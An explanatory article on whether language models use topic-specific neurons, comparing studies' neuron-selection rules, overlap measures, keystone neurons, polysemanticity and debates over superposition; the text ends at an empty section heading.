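# Topic-specific neuron activation and modularity in language models across layers

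## Neurons, topics, modules and how overlap is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns from all kinds of writing and uses the same stored numbers to continue a chemistry lecture or a lease. Researchers studying topic-specific activation ask whether texts on different topics make the network use different internal units, called neurons. Researchers studying modularity also ask whether those units form separable parts, so that an engineer could remove one part and leave the others working.

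Separable parts would make a model easier to shrink, edit and understand. *Modularity*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, gives the hope of understanding models as the reason for interest in modularity.

Published studies disagree about whether language models use separate neurons for different domains. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 46 tasks and concluded that language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, searched three models for neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one group of school subjects, and found none among 939,008. The two teams used different models, different rules for picking neurons and different meanings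 of "domain", so it isn't clear how far their findings actually conflict until those definitions are compared.

### From tokens to neurons

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token, it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) that serves as the token's first hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers.

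Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens, so that "bank" can carry a different meaning after "river". The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the blocks. The model uses the final token's sum to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores are its prediction.

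Neurons belong to the feed-forward block. In most current models the block carries out two steps, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, write in the usual way:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

y = W_down h

Here x is the hidden state that enters the block, and y is the vector that the block adds to it. The three W's are matrices (tables of numbers) that the model learned in training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative numbers close to zero, and turns moderate negative numbers into small negative ones.

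This gated form is fairly recent. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, had two matrices in the block and a rule between them that set negative values to zero. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several replacements at equal size and found that the gated ones predicted missing text a little better, but had no explanation for the gain. Model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen have since adopted the gated form (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

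The reason for calling each entry of h a neuron lies in the second step. Multiplying h by W_down gives a weighted sum,

y = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W_down. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, built their account of the older design on this sum: each unit matches a pattern in the incoming vector and, to the degree that it matches, adds its own fixed vector to the output. A gated neuron matches two patterns, one row of W_gate and one row of W_up. It therefore has its own incoming weights, its own outgoing weights and one number per token, its activation, that links them. The entries of the hidden state have no such independence, because every block reads mixtures of them, whereas SiLU and the gating act on each entry of h alone. Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 neurons in each layer, about 1.77 million in all.

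In a gated model, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Suppose a neuron's row of W_gate gives 2 and its row of W_up gives 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. If the row of W_up gives −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its vector with the same force. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a strongly negative activation is as much an action as a strongly positive one. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer and left the rest at exactly zero, so the active neurons were easy to identify. In a gated model, nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token, so researchers have to decide what counts as active.

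### Four claims about specialisation

Some experiments give a model questions on different topics, such as a thousand about biology and a thousand about law. These experiments have produced four different findings, which papers often discuss under one heading.

The weakest claim is that the topic is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can identify it from the activations. Such a classifier pools thousands of neurons, so it can succeed even if no single neuron changes much. If 10,000 neurons each shift by a twentieth of a standard deviation between two topics, and their fluctuations are independent, a classifier that adds up the shifts separates the topics by five standard deviations and misclassifies fewer than 1% of texts. Decodability does not show that the model uses the information.

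One claim about single neurons is that some are selective, meaning much more active for one domain than for the others. Decodability does not imply selectivity, as the arithmetic just given shows. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* placed every neuron of one middle layer according to its shares of topic, language and "archetype" (a recurring type of situation, such as a tipping point). It found that few neurons served only one of the three.

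*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports that topics and archetypes that often occur together also share neurons. For example, the neurons for the tipping point archetype tend to overlap with those for physics, the domain where it usually occurs.

The claim that different topics have different lists of most-used neurons is about sets. It can be true even if no neuron is strongly selective for a topic, because a cutoff turns small differences in rank into differences in membership. A neuron that ranks 490th for biology and 510th for law is in the top 500 for biology but not for law, though its activity may be almost the same for both.

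The strongest of the four findings comes from ablation, in which researchers set a topic's neurons to zero, to an average or to their values on some other input, and then measure what the model has lost. If the model gets worse on that topic but not on others, the neurons form a module, meaning that they work together on one function and removing them harms that function much more than others. The other three findings don't establish this, because a neuron can be very active on legal text without later layers using its output, and a set of very active neurons can be so useful in general that removing it harms every topic alike. "Module" also has a structural sense, which LessWrong takes from graph theory, where a module is a group of nodes with more links inside it than chance would give. Removing a structural module doesn't necessarily harm one function much more than others.

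In the removal test, taking out the neurons that matter most for a task will hurt that task almost by definition. Han and colleagues therefore chose neurons on one task and measured the damage on another, sometimes from the same domain and sometimes from a different one.

Armstrong and colleagues show that the four findings need not occur together in the same models. They sorted exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities with social sciences, and elementary science. A classifier identified the group with more than 85% accuracy, but no neuron passed the 60% threshold for selectivity. The sets of neurons most selective for each group hardly overlapped. Yet when the team silenced a group's set, the damage to that group was at most 2.4 times the average damage to the others. The same procedure gave ratios of at least 37 for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.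 So only the languages and code behaved like modules, although a paper that reported just the classifier and the near-disjoint sets could have made the school subjects look modular too.

### The topic of a text and the task it sets

A text has a topic and usually also requires the model to do a task. "The keys on the table" is about keys, and continuing it correctly requires grammatical agreement ("are", not "is"). A question about whether the keys would sink in a pool is also about keys, but answering it requires physical reasoning. A sum written in digits and a sum spelled out in English involve the same task but share hardly any words.

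Studies differ in whether they vary the topic or the kind of processing. Pan and colleagues compare 14 exam subjects, all tested with multiple-choice questions, so the topic changes while the format stays the same. Han and colleagues compare four domains that are kinds of processing, taken from research on the human brain. Topic also varies somewhat across these domains, since the social tasks all mention people and the physical tasks all mention objects and materials.

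The format of a text strongly affects which neurons are selected. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, collected chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text in two formats, one in which the model writes out an answer and one in which it picks from a list. Two samples with the same content and format shared 61% to 67% of their selected neurons on average, compared with 35% when the content was the same but the format differed. A study that takes its law texts from multiple-choice exams and its medical texts from articles will therefore find different neurons for law and medicine even in a model that processes the two subjects in the same way.

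### Rules for choosing a neuron set

Every comparison of neuron sets starts from a rule for choosing them, and the rule settles a good part of the result.

One family of rules is based on how often a neuron is active. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count a neuron as active on a token when the gated half of its activation, SiLU(W_gate x), exceeds zero, and ignore the other half. They record the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active, rescale the shares to add up to 1, and compute their entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread across languages. For example, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 10% of the tokens in each of two other languages has rescaled shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 and an entropy of 0.74. A neuron equally active in all three languages has the maximum entropy, 1.10. They keep the 1% of neurons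 with the lowest entropy, if they are active often enough in some language.

Different selection rules applied to the same counts can give very different results. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, keep the neurons that are active most often in each language, regardless of their activity in other languages. They want to study what languages share, and they consider the entropy rule poorly suited to that. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a baseline that selects every neuron whose activation stays above zero on all sentences of a language, which gives large sets with much overlap.

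Other rules use the size of the activation. Pan and colleagues average each neuron's activation over a subject's questions and take the top 500 in each layer. Their average keeps the sign, so a neuron that responds to law with strongly negative activations never enters the law set, and one that swings between +5 and −5 averages to zero. Armstrong and colleagues average absolute values instead, so strong activations count in either direction. With both methods, neurons that have high averages on all text enter every topic's list and raise the overlap.

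A share-based rule removes that effect by dividing a neuron's mean activity in one domain by the sum of its means over all domains:

share for domain d = M_d / (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_K)

With four domains, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has a share of 25% in each. To reach the 60% that Armstrong and colleagues require, it must be 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is on average in the other three. The required ratio depends on the number of domains and would be 1.5 with two domains and 19.5 with 14. No neuron in their study passes, but neurons could still have weaker preferences. In the model with the widest spread, the top 1% of neurons had shares of about 39% or more, or almost twice their average activity in the other domains. The rule also ignores how active a neuron is overall, so one that barely responds to anything can have a high share.

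Activation alone is not enough to measure how far a neuron moves the hidden state, because the neurons' output vectors wᵢ differ in length. A neuron with activation 2 and a vector of length 0.1 shifts the hidden state by 0.2, while one with activation 0.5 and a vector of length 1 shifts it by 0.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply a neuron's activity by the length of its output vector. Because they study models built from separate experts, they also multiply by the weight the model's router gives to the neuron's expert. Even a large shift may not affect the answer. Han and colleagues rank neurons by attribution score, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the correct answer. This is probably the biggest difference from the method of Armstrong and colleagues, who concede that selecting neurons by activity may miss some that matter.

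Rules that look for contrast tend to find it. *Psychological Concept Neurons* illustrates the problem with personality traits such as agreeableness.

The sets of units that *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) selects for different traits overlap far less than random sets would. The paper notes that its procedure looks for units that separate one trait from all the others, not for units that several traits share. The low overlap is therefore partly a product of the selection method. High overlap may likewise be partly a product of the method if it selects every highly active neuron.

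### The last token or the whole text

A neuron has one activation per token, so each study must also choose which tokens to use. Pan et al. and Han et al. measure at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Tang et al., Armstrong et al. and Zhou et al. pool activations across all tokens.

The last token is useful because attention can bring information from the whole prompt to it, and the model predicts its next word from there. For the same reason, it also carries much that is unrelated to the topic. Exam prompts often end in the same word and colon whatever their subject, and by then the model is computing which option to name. In a pilot experiment with complete multiple-choice prompts, Armstrong and colleagues found that the states at the final token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by the question's topic. They switched to averaging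 across the question text without the options.

Averages follow the words of the text more closely, so they pick up vocabulary along with topic. The form of the average also affects how neurons rank. In a text of 100 tokens, suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on a single token and zero elsewhere, while another has a steady 0.5. The steady neuron ranks higher by mean absolute activation (0.5 against 0.1). The score used by Zhou and colleagues, which is the square root of the summed squares, ranks the first neuron higher (10 against 5).

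### Overlap and chance

Once two topics each have a set of k neurons, the simplest comparison is the overlap fraction o, the number of neurons in both sets divided by k. Many papers prefer the Jaccard index J, also known as intersection over union, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number that belong to either set. If the sets share s neurons, the two together contain 2k − s different ones, so

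o = s / k

J = s / (2k − s) = o / (2 − o)

The two measures are equal at 0 and 1. In between, J is always smaller than o, and it is about half of o when the overlap is small.

Both o and J should be compared with the overlap expected between two random sets. If two sets of 500 neurons are drawn at random from a layer of 10,000, each neuron in one set has a 5% chance of being in the other, so the sets share 25 neurons on average. That gives o = 5% and J = 25/975, or about 2.6%. The standard deviation is just under 5 neurons, so even 50 shared neurons (o = 10%) would be very unlikely by chance. If two topics share 300 neurons, o is 60% and J is 300/700, or about 43%, so two researchers could report different overlap percentages from the same data.

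In general the chance value of o equals the share of neurons that the rule selects. Papers select anything from a twentieth of a percent to a tenth of all neurons, and their overlap figures move accordingly. The table converts some published figures for sets from different domains to the same measure. (The conversion from J is approximate where the source gives an average over many pairs.)

| Study and share of neurons selected | Reported overlap between domains | Overlap fraction o | Chance level of o | Multiple of chance |
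|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 0.1% | J = 3.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 58 |
| Han and colleagues, 5% | J = 10.2% | 18.5% | 5% | 3.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1% | o = 8.5–12.6% | 8.5–12.6% | 1% | 8–13 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 6.25% | o = 15.2–23.7% | 15.2–23.7% | 6.25% | 2.4–3.8 |
| Armstrong and colleagues, school subjects, 2% | J = 0–1.6% | 0–3.2% | 2% | 0–1.6 |

The 3.0% in the first row is some 58 times what random sets would share, although it looks like near-total separation and Han and colleagues describe the neurons as largely distinct. Part of that multiple arises because most of the selected neurons are in the same middle and late layers. If all of them were in a quarter of the layers, the overlap expected by chance would rise to 0.4%, still far below 5.8%. Tasks from different domains thus share a small percentage of their most important neurons, but much more than chance would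 explain.

By contrast, most pairs of school subjects overlap less than they would by chance. Two random sets of 2% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 1%, and most pairs of subjects fall well below that. This is because the selection rule uses shares that must add up to 100% for each neuron, so a neuron with a large share for biomedicine has little left for history. Only biomedicine and elementary science, which both include biology, overlap slightly more than chance.

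Expressing overlap as a multiple of chance does not make studies comparable either, because the highest possible multiple depends on set size. Identical sets reach 1,000 times chance when the rule selects 0.1% of neurons, but only 20 times chance when it selects 5%. It is safer to compare overlap between domains with overlap within a domain, using the same study and the same cutoff. Han and colleagues made this comparison at four cutoffs. With the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks from the same domain had a Jaccard index of 12.8% and tasks from different domains 2.4%, a ratio of 5.4. With the top 5%, the figures were 14.1% and 10.2%, a ratio of 1.4. Larger sets include less important neurons that many tasks share, and they also raise the overlap expected by chance.

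"Within a domain" means different things in different studies. Han and colleagues compare two different tasks, such as syllogisms and multiplication. Zhou and colleagues split each domain's documents into two halves and compare the halves, which measures how well the procedure reproduces its own result. At a cutoff of 6.25%, the halves shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, so that range, not 100%, is the baseline for the 15% to 24% overlap between domains.

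Some indices cover more than two sets. *RACE* (2026) compares mathematics, code and general text by dividing the number of neurons that all three sets share by the number that appear in any of them. At a cutoff of 1%, it obtains 8.5% for feed-forward neurons. This is a far stronger sign of sharing than a pairwise Jaccard index of 8.5%, since three random sets of that size would give about 0.003%.

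### Comparing whole groupings

With 46 tasks there are 1,035 pairs, and a table of 1,035 overlaps is hard to judge by eye. Researchers therefore let an algorithm group the tasks by overlap and ask how well its groups match the expected ones. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together, subtracts the number that chance would give for groups of those sizes, and divides by the largest value that this difference could take:

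adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both − expected number) / (maximum number − expected number)

Identical groupings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and those that agree less than expected by chance score below 0. The maximum here is the average of two counts, the number of pairs that each grouping puts together.

Suppose six tasks belong in two groups, ABC and DEF. An algorithm that returns ABCD and EF has misplaced one task. Four pairs are together in both groupings (AB, AC, BC and EF), compared with 2.8 expected by chance and a maximum of 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. An algorithm that returns ABD and CEF has swapped two tasks. Only two pairs are together in both groupings, compared with 2.4 expected by chance, so the index is −0.11, even though four of the six tasks are in the right group. With so few tasks, one or two errors lower the index sharply,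 which makes middling values easy to underrate.

Han and colleagues obtained a score of 0.78 when they grouped their 46 tasks by shared neurons and compared the groups with their four domains. They had set the algorithm to produce four groups, so the score measures how well those groups matched the domains, not whether four is the natural number of groups. The score also depends only on how the overlaps rank by size, so domains that shared half of their neurons could score just as high if tasks within each domain shared even more.

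## Which neurons are most active for each subject

The simplest way to look for topic-specific neurons is to give a model questions on several subjects and record which neurons are most active, without changing anything inside the model. Two studies from the second half of 2026 did this with school and university subjects, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

### The top 500 neurons for 14 subjects

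Pan and colleagues recorded neuron activations in Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model with 36 layers, as a pilot for a method that improves answers by amplifying certain neurons. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 13 named subjects plus an "other" category. For each subject, they listed the 500 neurons in each layer with the highest average activation at the last token. Each layer has 11,008 neurons, so two random lists would share about 23 neurons, or 4.5% of each list.

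In layer 25, where the pattern was clearest, related subjects shared more neurons than unrelated ones, and similar subjects formed visible blocks in the 14-by-14 matrix of overlaps. Very different subjects still shared a substantial part of their lists. The blocks were weaker near the first and last layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model relies on both shared components and "subject-specific neuron subsets". The lists don't support the second claim, since a neuron can rank high for law and almost as high for every other subject.

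The most active neurons differed by subject, but the average absolute activation of all neurons in a layer was nearly the same for all 14 subjects. Only some of the deeper layers showed noticeable differences between subjects in this average.

A small case study in the same paper compared a chemistry question with one from mathematics and one from economics. In lists of the 100 neurons with the highest averages for each subject, chemistry overlapped more with mathematics than with economics, but the difference was limited. The lists separated much better when a small trained network chose which neurons to amplify for each question. The chemistry question then shared 81% of its 100 most amplified neurons with the mathematics question and 45% with the economics question. It shared 88% with a second chemistry question and 96% with a paraphrase of itself. These percentages come from only five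 questions. They also don't describe ordinary activity, because the network had learned to pick neurons whose amplification helps the model answer correctly.

It's also unclear whether the blocks in the matrix reflect shared topics or shared kinds of reasoning. Exam questions in physics, chemistry and engineering share vocabulary, but many also require a calculation, and Pan and colleagues refer to subjects with similar content "or reasoning patterns". Because they measured at the last token, when the model is about to answer, the kind of reasoning could matter as much as the topic. Comparing chemistry questions that need arithmetic with ones that need only recall would help separate the two.

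### How many neurons prefer one subject

Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that are much more active for one subject group than for the others. They gave about a thousand questions in four subject groups to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and computed each neuron's domain share for each group. A neuron that is equally active for all four groups has a share of 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60%.

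That zero is more meaningful because the method does find selective neurons in other domains. In another run, with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code as the four domains, 1.14% of the neurons in the Qwen model passed the same threshold, as did 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral, or about 8,200 neurons in total. Silencing experiments also showed far more selective damage for languages and code than for school subjects.

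The comparison favours languages in two ways. First, the language samples differ in genre as well as language, because the English came from encyclopedia articles, the code from short programming problems, and the Spanish and Chinese from a translation collection. The school subjects all consist of exam questions in English. Second, the averages include all tokens. Nearly every token of a Chinese text is recognisably Chinese, but a biomedical question consists largely of words like "which", "of" and "following", which could appear in a question on any subject.

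Averaging can hide a neuron's preference for a subject. For example, a neuron might respond only to the names of cell parts, with an activation of 5 on those names and 0.1 on all other tokens. If the names make up one in 200 tokens of the biomedical questions, the neuron's average activation is about 0.125 in biomedicine and 0.1 in each of the other groups, which gives biomedicine a share of 29%. By this measure the neuron has almost no preference, although all its strong activations occur on biomedical text. The names would have to make up one in 14 biomedical tokens for the share to reach 60%.

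In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So in that model, an average over all tokens includes many activations that hardly affect the output.

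However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues tested dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. Dense models seem to depend more on weak activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of its neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In Google's dense Gemma 3 family, the share ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Armstrong and colleagues' averages are therefore probably less misleading than Tigges and colleagues' figures alone would suggest.

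Broad subject groups can also hide a neuron's preference for one subject. One of the four groups includes law, history, philosophy and economics. Suppose a neuron is ten times as active on law as on anything else, and law makes up a quarter of its group. The neuron's average for the whole group is only 3.25 times its average elsewhere, which gives a share of 52%, so it would fail the test. At most about 1% of neurons could be like this, because in each of the three models 99% had a share no higher than about 39%. But 1% of 939,008 is still about 9,400 neurons. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might reveal structure that theirs did not.

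### Different lists without reserved neurons

The two studies are compatible. In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, the lists of most active neurons can differ by subject even though no neuron belongs to any subject. The table gives the average activity of each group of neurons in four subjects.

| Number of neurons | Biology | Chemistry | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
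| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 9,100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The top 500 neurons for biology are the 300 busiest neurons and the 200 with an activity of 1.1 in biology. The chemistry list shares 400 of them, an overlap of 80%, and the law list shares only the 300 busiest, an overlap of 60%. As Pan and colleagues observed, related subjects share more neurons than unrelated ones, but unrelated ones still share many. A 10% preference for some subjects is enough to produce this entire pattern, even though no neuron in the layer has more than 27% (1.1 / 4.1) of its activity in one domain.

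Neurons that were active on only one subject would produce the same lists. If the 100 neurons in the third row were inactive on chemistry, law and history, their share for biology would be 100%, but all four lists would stay the same. A top-500 list doesn't show whether a neuron is active only on that subject or just slightly more active on it than on others, so the evidence against reserved neurons has to come from the shares.

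The overlap figures depend heavily on the 300 most active neurons. If they were excluded and each subject's list had 200 neurons, biology and chemistry would overlap by 50% and biology and law by 0%. An author could describe this layer as mostly shared or completely separate, depending only on whether those 300 neurons are counted.

### Neurons that are active for everything

Real models do contain neurons that are highly active whatever the text. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for them with only four prompts, one each for general questions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They let the model write a full answer to each prompt, averaged the absolute activation of every unit over the answer, and kept the units that ranked near the top on all four. They then silenced more and more of these, starting with the most active, until the model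 broke down. The units in the smallest set that caused a collapse are what they call keystone neurons. (They include channels of the attention blocks, so their "neurons" are not all feed-forward neurons.)

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has only 30 keystone neurons among its 1,245,184 units, and the version trained to follow instructions has 90. Silencing those 90 reduced that version's accuracy on MMLU, an older benchmark of four-option exam questions, from 71% to zero. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped producing usable answers. Silencing 90 random units left accuracy at 71%.

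The choice of prompts made little difference. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of different prompts, and the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of neurons ranged from 74% to 97% depending on the model. Keystone neurons have large activations that vary little relative to their average. These small variations from token to token evidently matter, because the model also collapsed when the team replaced each activation with that neuron's average over an answer.

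Keystone neurons appear in every subject's list, which raises the overlap between lists, but they are too few to explain most of the overlap between unrelated subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 1,077, one of the higher counts for a dense model, which is an average of about 38 in each of its 28 layers. Even if all 38 were feed-forward neurons, they would fill less than 8% of a top-500 list. In the Llama model with 90 keystone neurons, they would fill less than 1%. The rest of the overlap probably comes from a larger group of moderately active neurons, including some that respond to the end of any multiple-choice prompt.

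Domain shares largely avoid this problem, but Armstrong and colleagues still excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, mainly because silencing them in their experiments would have harmed performance in all domains at once.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Keystone neurons are unselective because they respond to everything. A polysemantic neuron can also be unselective, but it responds to a few particular things with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

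One proposed cause is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is a theory about how networks store concepts. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognise the concept it tracks. A reader of the post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. It would respond both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, which would seem unrelated to someone who had never heard of entropy.

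Two neurons are enough to show how superposition could work. Suppose a text on biology produces the activations (1, 0), a text on law (−0.5, 0.87) and a text on history (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120° apart, so a later layer can easily distinguish the topics. But neither neuron is specific to one topic. The first responds to all three, and the second responds equally strongly to law and history, with opposite signs. The scheme works well as long as texts rarely mix the topics. When law and biology occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the activation along each topic's arrow is only half what it would be if that topic occurred alone.

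Superposition would therefore explain why Armstrong and colleagues could identify the subject group from a model's activity without finding any neurons specific to it. The slight preferences in the table above would also produce this result, even without superposition.

*Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) was an early attempt to list the topics of individual neurons. Lim and Lauw worked from the weights of GPT-2, without recording its activity. For each neuron, they listed the words its output makes more likely and the words it makes less likely. They then searched the two lists for groups of ten words that often occur together on Wikipedia, and counted each group as a topic. One neuron in the smallest GPT-2 promoted words related to finance ("wholesale", "price", "demand"), visual appearance ("pale", "thin", "dark"), places, and sports.

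The words that a feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 promotes yielded between 7 and 11 topics on average, but random word lists yielded 5.8 topics each. The count is therefore weak evidence that the neurons are polysemantic, since a search through hundreds of words will usually find ten that belong together. The coherence of the topics is better evidence. The neurons' topics had an average coherence score of 0.12 to 0.13, about twice the 0.06 for random lists. The topics in GPT-2's neurons are thus probably not all products of chance, but the number per neuron is hard to trust.

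More recent methods group the texts that activate a neuron, and the groups need not be topics. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to break down a neuron's activations into clusters of meaning. In its example, a neuron has one cluster for statements of cause and another for uses of prepositions, both of which could occur in a text on any subject.

### The argument that neurons are cleaner than they looked

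In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed much of this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the evidence that convinced them of superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that both share.

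For language models, Cammarata's essay gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many of these also have minor functions close to it. Around 7% combine two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that the minor functions arise because a neuron extends its main function to similar cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

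Counting weaker activations makes a neuron look less specific to one subject. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds most strongly to the ship, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

Other work from 2026 supports parts of the argument. Since about 2023, many researchers have studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, assuming that neurons are too tangled to use directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with those features. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons have either a single role or one role with a far greater effect than the others, though they say some neurons are polysemantic.

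*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November post on Anthropic's alignment blog, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of the post's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.

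In August 2026, three other Anthropic researchers still described neurons as polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, depending on the context. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a neuron can take part in different computations in different contexts and still hardly ever contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

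Outside Goodfire, the reaction to Cammarata's essay was mixed. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. inneratom-ai points out that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. A full account of one prediction may therefore be very long, even if each neuron is easy to describe. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

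Even if Cammarata is roughly right, it doesn't follow that models have neurons for school subjects, because a neuron with one job can be useful in several subjects. The "John" neuron serves both computing and religion. The *Titanic* neuron is much narrower than history or engineering and could be useful in both. A subject would then correspond to a large collection of narrow neurons, most of them inactive on any given sentence, and two subjects would share neurons wherever they share concepts. That fits Pan and colleagues' finding that related subjects have more neurons in common. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' result of zero, since a neuron that responds to one ship or one first name has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

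Both selection rules would tend to miss such neurons. The "John" neuron acts through negative activations, so a signed average like that of Pan and colleagues would rank it lower for the subjects in which it is useful. An average of absolute values would count those activations, but background activity would outweigh them. A fairer test would take each neuron's strongest activations, positive and negative, and sort only those by subject. A neuron for "habeas corpus" would then count as a law neuron even if the phrase appeared only once in ten thousand tokens, and the "John" neuron would count partly towards computing and partly towards religion.

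## How texts on the same topic cluster in hidden states

Every block adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state shows the combined effect of the active neurons, which a list of those neurons doesn't. If a model treats legal and biological texts differently, the hidden states of legal texts should resemble one another more than they resemble those of biological texts. To check this, researchers treat each text's hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and look for clusters.

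In an early attempt in 2022, a researcher looked for modules in OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The researcher compared the hidden states for ten texts (four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code) using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After the first layer of the smaller model, most hidden states were fairly similar across all the texts. In later layers, they gradually became more similar for texts of the same kind and less similar for texts of different kinds, though the results were very noisy. The researcher found no strong evidence for or against modularity.

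A reader objected that comparing hidden states is an indirect test of which parts of the network process a text, and that recording which blocks became unusually active would show this directly. For example, suppose two neurons have output vectors that are at right angles and equally long. On a biology text both neurons have an activation of 1, while on a law text one has 1 and the other −1. The two summed outputs are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, even though the same two neurons produced both sums with activations of equal magnitude. Conversely, two different neurons with nearly identical output vectors could give two texts nearly the same hidden state.

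A component that all texts share can also dominate cosine similarity. If two hidden states share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 1 that is orthogonal to the other two, their similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. In OPT's individual attention heads, the researcher found that the main difference between texts usually came from one unusually large entry.

### Finding clusters without subject labels

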